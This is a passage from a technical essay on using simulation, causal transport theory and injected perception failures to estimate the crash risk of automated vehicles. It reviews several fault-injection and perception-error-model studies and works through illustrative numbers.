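Engineers obtain the weights by finding real failures and recording the conditions in which they happened. At one encounter every two kilometres, finding 100 failures takes about 2 million km of driving. If 70 of the 100 happen at night, the true share is probably between 60% and 79%, and the crash probability between 0.26 and 0.33. With only 10 failures, 7 of them at night, the crash probability could be from 0.17 to 0.38. Engineers can measure the failure rate separately by day and by night and take the share of night encounters from traffic data, so the test drives need not contain the usual share of night driving.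 However, the search for failures has to be equally thorough in both conditions. If reviewers find every daytime failure but only half of those at night, the night share appears to be 54%, and the estimate falls from 0.295 to 0.24.

### When "night" stands for something else

Pearl and Bareinboim vary their medical example by replacing age with language skills. Language skills don't influence how the treatment works, but they are correlated with age, which does. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level. If so, the effect measured at that level in Los Angeles does not hold in New York, even though the effect at each age is the same in both cities.

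Night could be a stand-in of this kind. The crash probability after a gap might depend on traffic speed, and be 0.2 on slow streets and 0.6 on fast roads. If the simulated nights are split evenly between the two, the average is 0.40. If three quarters of real night-time failures happen on fast roads, the real night figure is 0.50, and the overall figure is 0.365 instead of 0.295. This error would remain even if the simulator were accurate in every detail. Including road type in z would correct it, but gives four conditions instead of two. Each further variable multiplies the number of conditions, and engineers have to find enough real failures in every one.

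Reweighting can also introduce an error where there was none. This happens if dusk is labeled night in the simulation campaign but day in the road data, because the recorded shares of night then differ even though the light is the same. As Pearl and Bareinboim show, cases where reweighting helps and cases where it harms can produce identical data when the variable that matters is not recorded, so the analyst has to know what caused the difference.

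### When braking, people or the planner differ

Reweighting cannot correct errors in the simulated crash probability within each condition. A weighted average of 0.05 and 0.40 cannot exceed 0.40, so if a real car crashes after 60% of gaps at night, reweighting cannot produce the true overall crash probability of 0.435.

Braking is the simplest case. A car travelling at 50 km/h that has 18 metres left when the pedestrian reappears can stop in time if it brakes at 7 m/s². On a damp road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs more than 19 metres and hits her at about 13 km/h. A simulator that models only dry-road braking would record no crash for this gap, by day or by night.

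A real pedestrian may jump back or freeze when she notices that the car isn't slowing down, while a simulated one may keep walking at constant speed. The planner can also behave differently in simulation, even though its software is the same. If the injection tool returns the pedestrian to the object list with her exact position and speed, the planner can react at once. Real tracking software may need several frames to estimate her speed again, so the car brakes later. Engineers can measure these differences by running the same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle.

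In the selection diagram, these differences add a square node pointing to the crash variable, so no set of conditions is S-admissible. The theory still permits an estimate if road data alone are enough to determine the effect, but the simulator then contributes nothing to it.

Splitting the causal chain is a partial remedy. Pearl and Bareinboim show that an analyst can sometimes take one link from experiments in the source and another from measurements in the target. Suppose the planner behaves the same in both settings, and the gap affects whether the car crashes only through the distance left when it starts to brake. In the simulator, braking starts with 11 metres left in 10% of runs, with 18 metres left in 20%, and earlier in the rest. With the simulated brakes, only the first group crashes, so the estimated crash probability is 0.10. If track tests show that the real car fails to stop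 within 18 metres in a quarter of attempts, the corrected estimate is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.15. The track tests only require hard braking, without a perception failure or a pedestrian.

### Models that differ in detail

A simulator is much coarser than the road, although the discussion so far has treated them as having the same variables. For example, a simulator may use a single number for grip in place of tyre wear, tyre temperature and the depth of water on the asphalt. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Its main requirement is that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) applies this requirement to simple models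 that replace detailed simulations, so that policymakers can use them to study interventions.

The requirement is strict because one coarse intervention usually corresponds to many detailed ones. The coarse model is valid only if every fault that a one-second deletion can represent leads to the same crash probability, but mud that also hides a cyclist leads to a different one.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways to measure whether a simplified model is a valid account of a detailed one. They used ten artificial systems for which the right answer was known, and deliberately broke each simplified model or its system. Only measures based on interventions, rather than on agreement in normal operation, reliably separated the valid models from the broken ones, and only when the interventions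 included variables that the simplified model leaves out. For driving, this suggests that engineers should vary tyre temperature on a physical car before they accept a simulator that leaves it out. The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose sometimes needed only about 30 interventions, but they could intervene freely in both models, which engineers cannot do with traffic on a public road.

Felekis and colleagues combine causal abstraction with transport, but their method does not handle differences in level of detail between source and target. Both must have the same variables, diagram and interventions, and only some mechanisms may differ. The method helps when exact transport is impossible or when there are no data from the target. The analyst states which mechanisms may differ and by how much. The method then adjusts the source model for the worst case in that range and calculates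 an interval that contains the target effect as long as the real difference stays within the stated limit.

For example, if the real crash probability after a gap is within 0.15 of the simulated 0.40 at night, and within 0.03 of the simulated 0.05 by day, the overall crash probability after a gap is between 0.18 and 0.41.

The result then depends on the stated limit. Felekis and colleagues tested their method on data about tree cover and dissolved oxygen in urban streams, where it produced a wide interval and a narrow one for each of four effects. The narrow intervals contained all four true values only when the limit was at least as large as the real difference between the streams. When the researchers used observational data from the target to set the limit, it was far too small, and the narrow intervals missed the true values every time, although the wide ones did not.

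The method also assumes a known diagram, linear relationships and an accurate source model. Crashes are far from linear. With 18 metres left, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 7 still avoids a collision, but at 5 it crashes. The method also treats the source model as a trusted reference, so errors in estimating that model do not widen the interval.

### Differences that nobody has listed

All these methods require a list of the mechanisms that differ. A critic can object that no such list is complete, because a simulator and a road differ in more ways than anyone can name. The theory gives this objection some weight. An analyst who cautiously puts a square on every variable can transport nothing. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example in which whether transport is possible depends on a single arrow, so one overlooked influence may invalidate a result.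 *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets when the diagram is unknown, but no method can select an unmeasured variable.

Pearl and Bareinboim accept that the analyst must know, at least roughly, where the settings differ. They also remark that researchers prefer declaring threats to validity, which sounds prudent, to stating the assumptions they make privately, which would invite criticism. That criticism is useful in a safety case because reviewers can challenge only the assumptions that are written down.

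The more convincing reply is that a safety argument needs to list only the differences that could change its conclusion, and many cannot. Differences in how failures arise don't change the effect of a given failure, although they change the weights. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, add that an analyst who transports a contrast between two interventions can leave out causes of the outcome that do not modify this contrast. If something on real roads adds 0.001 to the crash probability both with and without a gap, the difference between the two probabilities stays the same. But something that doubles both probabilities also doubles the difference, so the analyst has to know how a factor affects them before leaving it out.

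A limit on the acceptable risk shortens the list further. If the safety case allows this gap to add 20 crashes per million km, then at the example's encounter and failure rates, the crash probability after a gap can be at most 0.40. The estimate of 0.295 meets this limit and would still meet it if the night figure rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The developer therefore has to show that the differences between simulator and road together add no more than 0.15 at night, but doesn't have to name each one. The interval of 0.18 to 0.41 extends slightly past the limit because it also allows for an error by day. If the allowance were 50 crashes per million km, no simulation would be necessary, since even a crash after every gap would not exceed it.

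Someone still has to justify the 0.15. The simulator cannot provide the evidence because it lacks the mechanisms in question, and experts cannot estimate the influence of mechanisms they haven't thought of. A physical test is better evidence because every mechanism present during the test affects the result, whether or not anyone has listed it. But it covers only the conditions of that test, and engineers learn nothing about how a frightened person reacts from testing with a dummy on a dry track.

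## Experiments that inject perception failures into simulated vehicles

The crash probabilities in the running example are invented, but several research groups have measured the effects of perception failures in simulators. Their experiments range from a single run per fault to thousands of runs at one intersection. The meaning of their results depends heavily on which failures they chose to inject, how often, and into what kind of car.

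### Eighteen thousand crossings of one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues simulated one manoeuvre 18,356 times. The automated car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street. Five other cars approach from the left at up to 54 km/h and have right of way. A run ends when the automated car crosses, hits another car, or stops permanently because it finds no gap.

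The control software is deliberately simple. It predicts when the intersection will be free, picks the nearest gap that the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. In every run, a sensor model added ordinary measurement error to the other cars' positions. This was the only error in the 8,695 baseline runs, while an injection module distorted the object list further in the other 9,661.

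The researchers ran the module under 200 conditions, about 50 times each. The conditions combined 20 configurations, which specify details such as which car disappears or the angle by which positions rotate, with five probabilities of failure (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) and two kinds of persistence. For an intermittent failure, the module makes a random draw in every control cycle, which lasts 14.5 milliseconds on average. For a permanent failure, it draws once at the start, and if the failure occurs, it lasts for the whole run.

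With the module on, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times those of the baseline (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 3.85). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, which for rare events is close to the probability itself. The published statistics correspond to about 112 collisions in the baseline runs (1.3%) and 375 in the runs with the module on (3.9%). The crash probabilities in the table below are calculated from the odds ratios and the baseline collision rate.

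| Type of failure | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Crash probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 6.4% | 30 |
| Blind region | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 6.0% | 30 |
| Angular drift (rotated positions) | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 3.2% | 80 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 2.8% | 30 |
| Latency (late information) | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 2.3% | 20 |
| Linear drift (wrong distances) | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.9% | 10 |

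The intervals for missed detections and blind regions overlap almost completely, as do those for angular drift and phantoms, so the ranking within each pair is uncertain. The data do support a divide between failures that remove cars from the list and failures that leave them on it but add to, delay or distort the information. Linear drift had no statistically significant effect on collisions, but only about 480 runs tested it and about nine of them ended in a crash, so it could still double the odds of a collision.

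A car that stops and never crosses, for example because it detects phantom traffic, gets the same "no collision" score as one that crosses safely. Nascimento and colleagues want later studies to report unsuccessful crossings too.

### What the 3.09 averages over

The overall ratio weights the 200 conditions roughly equally, and 80 of them are angular drift because that type has eight configurations. Weighting the six types equally would change the ratio little, to about 3.0.

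The choice of probabilities matters much more. At 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline (odds ratios of 0.64 and 1.00). They were 2.36 times the baseline at 10%, 3.47 times at 25% and 8.53 times at 50%. The 50% setting was used in a fifth of the runs with the module on but accounted for about half of their collisions. Without that setting, the overall odds ratio would have been about 1.9, and with only the two lowest settings it would have been below 1.

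Nascimento and colleagues chose these levels to range from rare to frequent failures, not to match any real perception system. That suits their main purpose of showing that the injection module works, but it means that readers cannot take 3.09 as the factor by which perception failures raise a car's crash risk, even for the simulated car.

The label "injected" is also misleading for many runs, because they contain no failure. In a permanent condition at 1%, about 99 runs in 100 have none. With some 50 runs per condition, about three in five of these conditions probably never had a failure. Averaged over the five levels, a failure occurs in 18.2% of the runs labelled permanent. All the permanent runs together had 3.86 times the baseline odds of a crash, or a crash probability of about 4.8%. If the runs without a failure crashed as often as the baseline, the runs with one must have crashed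 about 21% of the time, which is sixteen times the baseline rate. This sixteenfold increase is a better estimate of the effect of a failure that lasts the whole crossing than 3.09 or 3.86.

Intermittent failures are at the other extreme and produce very short gaps. Even at a 50% failure rate, a missed car reappears after about 29 milliseconds on average. A one-second gap would need 69 misses in a row, which practically never happens when each cycle is an independent draw. So the experiment covers flickering and total loss, but not the intermediate-length gap in the running example.

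### A difference that the failures cannot explain

Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to the nearest crossing vehicle. The minimum distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 7.02 metres with the module on, which they interpret as a loss of safety margin. Linear drift cut the distance by 1.52 metres without a significant rise in collisions, and they suggest it may be a latent risk.

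The numbers don't fit that interpretation. In the permanent conditions, the average distance fell by 1.73 metres, although only about 18.2% of the runs contained a failure. Even if all those runs had ended at a distance of zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 metres. Most of them can't have ended that way, because fewer than 5% of the permanent runs ended in a collision. The distance must have shrunk in runs where the module injected nothing, unless failures occurred much more often than the stated probabilities imply. The distance also fell about as much at the 1% setting (1.62 metres) as at the 25% setting (1.52 metres), which suggests the same thing.

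The module may change something besides the object list, such as the timing of the control loop, or the baseline runs may have differed in some other way. A control group with the module on and the probability set to zero would help show which. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many failures became active.

The collision results are probably less affected. At 1% and 5%, collisions were no more frequent than in the baseline, so whatever shortened the distances apparently did not cause crashes by itself. In a comparison of only the runs with the module on, which leaves out the baseline, the odds of a collision at 50% were about 13 times those at 1%.

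### One crash in 78 crossings

Even in the baseline, the simulated car crashes in about 1 of 78 crossings. At ten such crossings a day, it would crash roughly every eight days. Nascimento and colleagues give no real crash rate per crossing, but no developer could put such a car on the road. They cite US crash reports to justify simulating an intersection. Of the reports in which the vehicle was moving and someone alleged an injury, 34.8% involved crashes at intersections. As they point out, the crash reports don't account for how much the vehicles drove, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

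The baseline crashes may come from the sensor error, which was always on, or from the simple controller, and the experiment does not separate the two. It compares ordinary imperfect perception with perception that has an additional failure. A developer may well want that comparison, but only if the ordinary imperfections are realistic.

A high baseline collision rate also makes it hard to apply the result to a better car. Suppose a real car collides in 1 of a million such crossings. In the simulator, the injected failures multiplied the risk by about 3, adding 2.6 percentage points. If they multiply the real car's risk by the same factor, the rate rises to about 3 per million. If they add the same number of percentage points, it rises to about 26,000 per million. The experiment is compatible with both. A failure that sends the car into a gap that isn't there will probably do so however well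 the car otherwise drives, which favours the larger figure.

Nascimento and colleagues say the size of the effects depends on the scenario and software they tested, but they expect the classification of failures and the injection method to apply to other vehicles. They did not save the random seeds of individual runs, so nobody can repeat a particular crash with the failure removed to check whether the failure caused it.

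### Searching for the worst fault

When faults are injected at random, most occur at moments when they can do no harm. In 2019, Jha and colleagues tried to avoid simulating these harmless faults with DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults are dangerous before it simulates them. They tested it on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu.

DriveFI measures danger by the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

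Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is in a safe state as long as δ is positive both along the road and sideways. In the running example, a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop and the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, so δ is about 11 metres. After a one-second gap, she is 11 metres away and δ is about −3 metres.

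A fault f is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative under do(f). DriveFI looks for such faults in five steps:

1. It simulates a drive without faults and records the variables of the driving software in every frame.
2. For each frame and each candidate fault, a Bayesian network estimates the car's speed, heading and steering angle one time step later under do(f).
3. From these values, equations of motion give the new stopping distance and thus the new δ.
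4. If δ is no longer positive, DriveFI keeps the fault as a candidate.
5. It injects the candidates into the simulator, one at a time, to see whether the hazard really occurs.

The arrows in the network follow data from the car's model of its surroundings through planning and control to the throttle, brakes and steering, over three successive time steps. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep the values recorded in the fault-free drive.

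Jha and colleagues compiled a list of 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate one by one. DriveFI selected 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of those led to hazards when injected. These faults were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes (single camera frames). In one motorway example, another car cut in and reduced the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment and the autonomous car crashed, though the same fault might have done nothing a moment earlier.

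The 5,000 random injections, by contrast, produced no hazard. Of the single-bit errors, 1.93% changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the software recovered every time. Another 7.35% of injections made the computer crash or hang, which Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle.

The 82% hazard rate (460 hazards in 561 injections) measures how well the network predicts, not how often faults are dangerous. DriveFI showed only 460 of the 98,400 faults on the whole list, or 0.47%, to be hazardous. Even this is not a probability for a real car, because the list gives every fault the same weight. Deleting an obstacle and setting the brake command to zero could each be one entry, although one may happen a thousand times as often as the other.

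DriveFI outperformed random injection partly because it tested harsher faults, not only because it chose the right moment. If the 5,000 random injections had been an even sample of that list, they should have hit about 23 hazards. They evidently covered a different mix, which included flipped bits that rarely reach the brakes.

If a search for the worst faults confirms even one hazard, it refutes the claim that no single corrupted value can endanger the car, and it gives the developer something specific to fix. The search does not measure how often the fault would occur in service. A hazard that requires a particular wrong value during a particular tenth of a second may never occur in the life of a fleet.

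A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the car is safe. DriveFI discards faults without simulating them if its network predicts that they are harmless. The network assumes linear relationships and predicts only one step ahead, about 0.13 seconds, whereas a one-second gap lasts seven or eight steps. Engineers could check a random sample of the discarded faults. If they checked 300 and none caused a hazard, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded faults are hazardous. But DriveFI discarded nearly 98,000 faults, so almost a thousand of them could still be hazardous, twice as many as DriveFI found.

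### Sensor faults in a complete driving stack

Nascimento and colleagues bypassed the perception software, but *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) describes experiments that included it. Its team connected CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, and altered the sensor messages sent from CARLA to Autoware. Autoware's perception software then processed the altered messages.

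The team tested five signals: lidar, satellite positioning, and three outputs of the inertial unit, which measures the car's movement (the gyroscope's rate of turn, the accelerometer's readings and the estimated orientation). In each run, one signal either stopped or became very noisy. For lidar, severe noise meant displacing every measured point by 2% to 10% of its distance. The fault began at one of five places on an urban route, including a stop sign and a crossing with a pedestrian, and lasted until the end of the run. The team ran each combination of signal, fault type and place once, for a total of 50 runs. In 25 further runs with only normal sensor noise, the car completed the route every time.

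| Faulty signal | Signal falls silent | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Car drives on until it collides | Car stops and runs out of time |
| Gyroscope | Car completes the route | Collisions, lane departures and timeouts |
| Satellite positioning, accelerometer, orientation | Car completes the route | Car completes the route |

Losing the lidar completely was worse than receiving bad lidar data, but bad gyroscope data was worse than none. According to the team, Autoware ignores missing gyroscope readings and corrects its heading by matching lidar data to a map, whereas noisy readings push the heading off between corrections. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not record what happened inside the software and leaves that to future work.

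With one run per combination, the experiment cannot give crash probabilities. The ten satellite positioning runs passed without an incident, but that result is compatible with a crash in a quarter of such runs. Repeating the silent failures would add little, because the simulator ran in a mode designed to reproduce the same events each time. Different routes would be more informative. The team warns that satellite positioning might matter more on open highways, where lidar has fewer landmarks to match with the map. Only the noisy gyroscope gave varying results, so the team added five runs at each place and confirmed that the car was unstable.

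The camera functions also did not work in the version of Autoware that the team used, so lidar was the only sensor that could detect a pedestrian. The collisions show what happens to a car without a second sensor and without an effective reaction to missing lidar messages. A developer whose car has both can't conclude much from the collisions about that car's risk. The team calls its results "relative indicators" of resilience.

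The experiment is more useful as a test of fault handling. The car stopped when its lidar data was noisy but kept driving when it received no lidar data. This is a specific defect in one configuration, and developers can check other software for it.

### Recognising an obstacle without braking for it

All these experiments disturb the information that reaches the planner. A crash can also happen when the information is present but has too little influence on the plan. These two causes are hard to tell apart in a driving system without an object list, because there is no list to check for, say, a missing pedestrian.

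In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and generates a path. They built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the generated paths ran into it at six sites, and 65.0% did at six other sites.

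A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's visual representation whether a scene contained an obstacle, so missing information did not cause the failure. Yet in every scene with an obstacle at 8 to 12 metres, the model planned to drive into it. To find what controlled the plan, the researchers removed one input at a time in 120 recorded drives. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The written reasoning had even less influence. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle from lengthwise to broadside, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

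These tests score a single planned path, but a car might still correct its plan as it gets closer. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop simulations in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. In 24 scenes, braking was the only way to avoid a stopped vehicle ahead. The model slowed the car by about 2 m/s and still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. There were no collisions when the vehicle ahead kept driving.

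The researchers also tested whether the model could brake at all. While it generated a path, they used the obstacle's exact position to push the path towards one that stops short of the obstacle, without changing the network. In the same 24 scenes, collisions fell from 13 to zero, so the model can produce a safe stop but does not do so by itself. A real car would not know the obstacle's exact position, and the researchers present the intervention as a diagnosis rather than a finished remedy.

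Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's success shows that information about the obstacle is present, not that the model uses it. All the hazards were synthetic. The researchers chose simulation because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so real recordings hardly ever contain the critical moment. They say they are not estimating how often real collisions occur.

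Their result makes injection experiments harder to interpret. If a car already hits the obstacle in 13 of 24 scenes, hiding the obstacle can add at most 11 collisions. If the planner always braked in time for what it detected, hiding the obstacle could add 24. A small measured effect may therefore mean that the car copes well with missing information, or that it uses the information poorly when it has it. Developers should report the crash probabilities with and without the failure, not just their difference or ratio.

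### Direction, mechanism and ranking

The direction of an effect is the easiest result to establish, but it holds only for the configuration tested. At Nascimento and colleagues' simulated intersection, failures that hid or invented the first crossing car raised the odds of a collision to 6.09 times the baseline, while the same failures applied to the third car lowered them to 0.24 times. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, and one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such patterns to the layout and the traffic. A safety case that cites only the average effect of latency would hide a possible threshold between the two delays, which designers need to know about.

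Claims about mechanism are more convincing when researchers have intervened on the proposed mechanism. Cercola and colleagues did this by forcing the obstacle's position to influence the path. The explanation of how the noisy gyroscope affects Autoware hasn't been tested this way. Researchers could give the software the correct heading while leaving the gyroscope noisy, then see whether the car drives straight again.

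To decide which failure to fix first, a developer needs to know how often each one occurs as well as how much harm it does. In the intersection study, missed detections raised the crash probability by about 5 percentage points and latency raised it by about 1. If latency occurred more than five times as often as missed detections, it would cause more crashes in total. Developers can determine whether it does only from recordings of the actual perception system.

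## Error models fitted to real perception systems

In the injection experiments described so far, engineers chose how often perception fails and for how long. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also sets its errors by hand and describes them as a proxy for degraded perception. Engineers can replace such choices with measurements by fitting a perception error model. They run a real perception system on recorded drives, compare its object lists with what was actually there, and make the simulator produce errors at the measured rates.

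### From recorded drives to error rates

*PEM* describes the procedure with public recordings and open-source software:

1. The researchers took nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore, with labels that give the true positions of surrounding objects twice a second. They replayed the sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and stored its object lists.
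2. They paired each labelled object with a detection at most 10 metres away. An object without a partner counted as missed.
3. They sorted the objects by position, using sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep, and by how much of the object was visible, in four levels.
4. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated seven numbers: the probability of losing a detected object, the probability of finding a missed one again, and five that describe the errors in distance and angle.
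5. In the simulator, the model goes through the true objects one by one. It draws at random whether each is detected, given whether it was detected a step earlier, and shifts the detected ones by a random position error.

The two probabilities come from counting. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 cases in which the software had detected a fully visible object 20 to 30 metres ahead, and in 50 of them it had lost the object by the next label. In another 125 cases the software was missing such an object, and in 50 of those it had found the object by the next label. The probability of losing an object is then 50/1,000 = 0.05, and the probability of finding it again is 50/125 = 0.4. Together they give a miss rate of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 11% and an average gap of 1/0.4 = 2.5 labels, or 1.25 seconds.

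These probabilities apply to half-second steps. If a simulator applied them ten times a second without converting them, the average gap would shrink to a quarter of a second. Because the data are labelled only twice a second, they also omit any gap that begins and ends between two labels.

The researchers point out that the matching rule also affects the result. A detection 9 metres from the pedestrian counts as a detection with a large position error, but if the detection is 11 metres away, the pedestrian counts as missed. The data are also spread thinly, because the grid has 120 zones out to 100 metres, which makes 480 combinations of zone and visibility and 3,360 numbers to estimate. The researchers therefore pull each estimate towards those of the neighbouring zones, more strongly where there are fewer data. A zone without any data gets its neighbours' average.

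Neural networks can model perception errors without a grid. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) trains one to turn a simple description of the scene into realistic perception outputs, including predictions of where other road users will go. *Perception Imitation* (2023) similarly imitates one specific detector. A network may learn patterns that nobody thought to specify, but a reviewer can look up the miss rate for a zone more easily in a grid.

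### Scattered misses and long gaps

Two detectors with the same miss rate can pose very different levels of danger. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) showed this with an earlier version of the error model, whose parameters were set by hand. In the simulation, a car controlled by Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while that vehicle kept disappearing from the object list. More runs ended without a collision as the car detected the vehicle in more frames, but detecting it in more than about 75% of frames made no further difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and if they were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

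The 75% figure is not a general safety threshold, because it comes from invented errors, one version of Apollo, and scenarios in which the vehicle ahead was always in the car's path. When a pedestrian crossed the road instead, the danger came from frequent short interruptions in tracking. Piazzoni and colleagues let the car detect her in every frame but made the tracking software lose her at random. Each time, the software treated her as a new object and could not compute her speed. As the probability of losing her approached 50%, the planner no longer predicted that she would cross the car's path, and the car did not brake.

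An invented example shows how both results can hold. A perception system produces ten object lists a second, and a pedestrian is in view for ten seconds, or 100 frames. Detector A has a 10% probability of missing the pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames. Detector B misses the pedestrian for 10 consecutive frames, starting at any of the first 91 frames with equal probability. Both detectors miss the pedestrian in 10% of frames on average.

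The pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is 25 metres away. At 50 km/h it covers 1.4 metres per frame and needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it has to start braking no later than eight frames after her first step. Once it starts, it brakes until it stops.

If the planner brakes as soon as the list shows her on the road, detector A causes a collision only if it misses nine frames in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Detector B causes a collision if its gap starts in the frame when she steps onto the road or the frame before, which are 2 of the 91 possible starting frames.

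A more cautious planner might wait for five consecutive frames in which she is detected, to confirm that she is moving into the road, and restart the count after each miss. It still stops in time if there are no misses. With detector A, it stops in time only if the nine frames from her first step onwards include five detections in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁵ × (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.83. With detector B, it fails to stop in time for 10 of the 91 possible starting frames.

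| | Detector A: scattered misses | Detector B: one-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Collisions if the planner brakes at once | 0.0000001% | 2% |
| Collisions if it waits for five frames in a row | 17% | 11% |

Detector B is far more dangerous with the first planner, and detector A is more dangerous with the second. An error model therefore has to reproduce the pattern of misses over time, and a developer has to test it with the planner the car will use.

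The model in *PEM* meets the first requirement only in part. Because each detection depends on the previous one, the model gets the average gap length right, but it also fixes how gap lengths vary around that average. With a 0.4 probability of finding the object again in each frame, the average gap is 2.5 frames, and 0.6⁹ = 1% of gaps last ten frames (one second) or more. If 90% of a real detector's gaps lasted one frame and 10% lasted 16, perhaps because it loses most people only briefly but people in dark coats for longer, the average would also be 2.5 frames. The fitted model would then match the detector's miss rate and average gap, but produce only a tenth as many gaps of a second or longer.

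### What changed when the errors came from data

*PEM* fitted three models by feeding Apollo's perception software different parts of the sensor data. It ran each model 500 times in each of three simulated scenarios and counted how often the car came within a metre of an obstacle, which it considered as severe as a collision.

| Sensors | Jaywalking pedestrian | Slower vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
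| Front camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A result of zero in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The camera did worst when the pedestrian was the only obstacle. The researchers explain that a second obstacle made the car drive more slowly, which left it more room.

In the scenario with only the pedestrian, the camera model detected her about as often as the other two did. It failed because it put her in the wrong place, so the planner did not predict the collision. In the 2020 experiments, hand-set position errors with a spread of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees had made no major difference to safety. The Apollo versions differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer who had relied on the hand-set errors could have dismissed position errors, which later made the camera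 model fail in nearly every run of this scenario.

The 99.2% figure applies to a hypothetical car that combines Apollo's software with the sensors of the nuScenes recording vehicles. The software was not designed for those cameras and may judge distances badly with them. The model also doesn't account for object class, so a pedestrian disappears as often as a lorry in the same zone with the same visibility. It doesn't generate false detections either, so the simulated car never brakes for objects that aren't there. The researchers say the main limitation of their approach is that they have to define and model each type of error explicitly. They suggest adding object size, object class and weather in later versions.

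### Deriving errors from fog, rain and darkness

Weather is difficult to add by fitting alone, because the recordings would have to include enough fog, at every distance, to estimate the error rates. Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, start from the causes instead. Their group, which includes engineers from Volvo Cars, models how the surroundings degrade a camera image and derives the perception errors from that. The model is a Bayesian network with three chains of causes:

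| Causes | What they change | Perception error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak contrast with the background, distance, fog, rain or spray on the lens, scratches, darkness | Contrast, and its ratio to image noise | Missed object |
| Droplets on the lens, hot air above the road, conversion to a digital image | Sharpness | Wrong size or position |
| Positions of two vehicles relative to the camera | Overlap of their outlines in the image | Two vehicles reported as one |

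The third chain arises because detectors often produce several boxes for one object. The software therefore deletes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When one car partly hides another, this step may delete a real car's box.

Fei and colleagues based the probabilities on physical relationships with added random noise, engineering assumptions and rules of thumb, rather than on recordings of a real detector. For example, they assume that detection typically fails when the normalised contrast is below 10, and that a contrast above 30 is usually enough. The corresponding limits for the contrast-to-noise ratio are 3 and 6. They call the model a proof of concept and plan to calibrate it with real sensor data. Until then, a safety case can use it to show how a car reacts to plausible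 errors, but not as a source of failure rates.

At each time step, the network receives the simulated weather, light and object positions, calculates the probability of each error, and alters the object list at random before a driver assistance function receives it. Fei and colleagues compared the results with ideal sensing, in which the function receives every object that is not hidden or out of view, without error. They tested three scenarios:

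- The car approached a stationary vehicle in the dark. The vehicle repeatedly vanished from the list for short periods, but the car slowed down almost exactly as it did with ideal sensing.
- It followed a moving vehicle in fog and rain. The vehicle's size and distance fluctuated, and it sometimes disappeared. The car's speed hardly changed, although its acceleration became unsteady.
- The vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another in front of it. The model merged the two into one wide object that seemed closer than it was, and the car braked noticeably when it had no need to.

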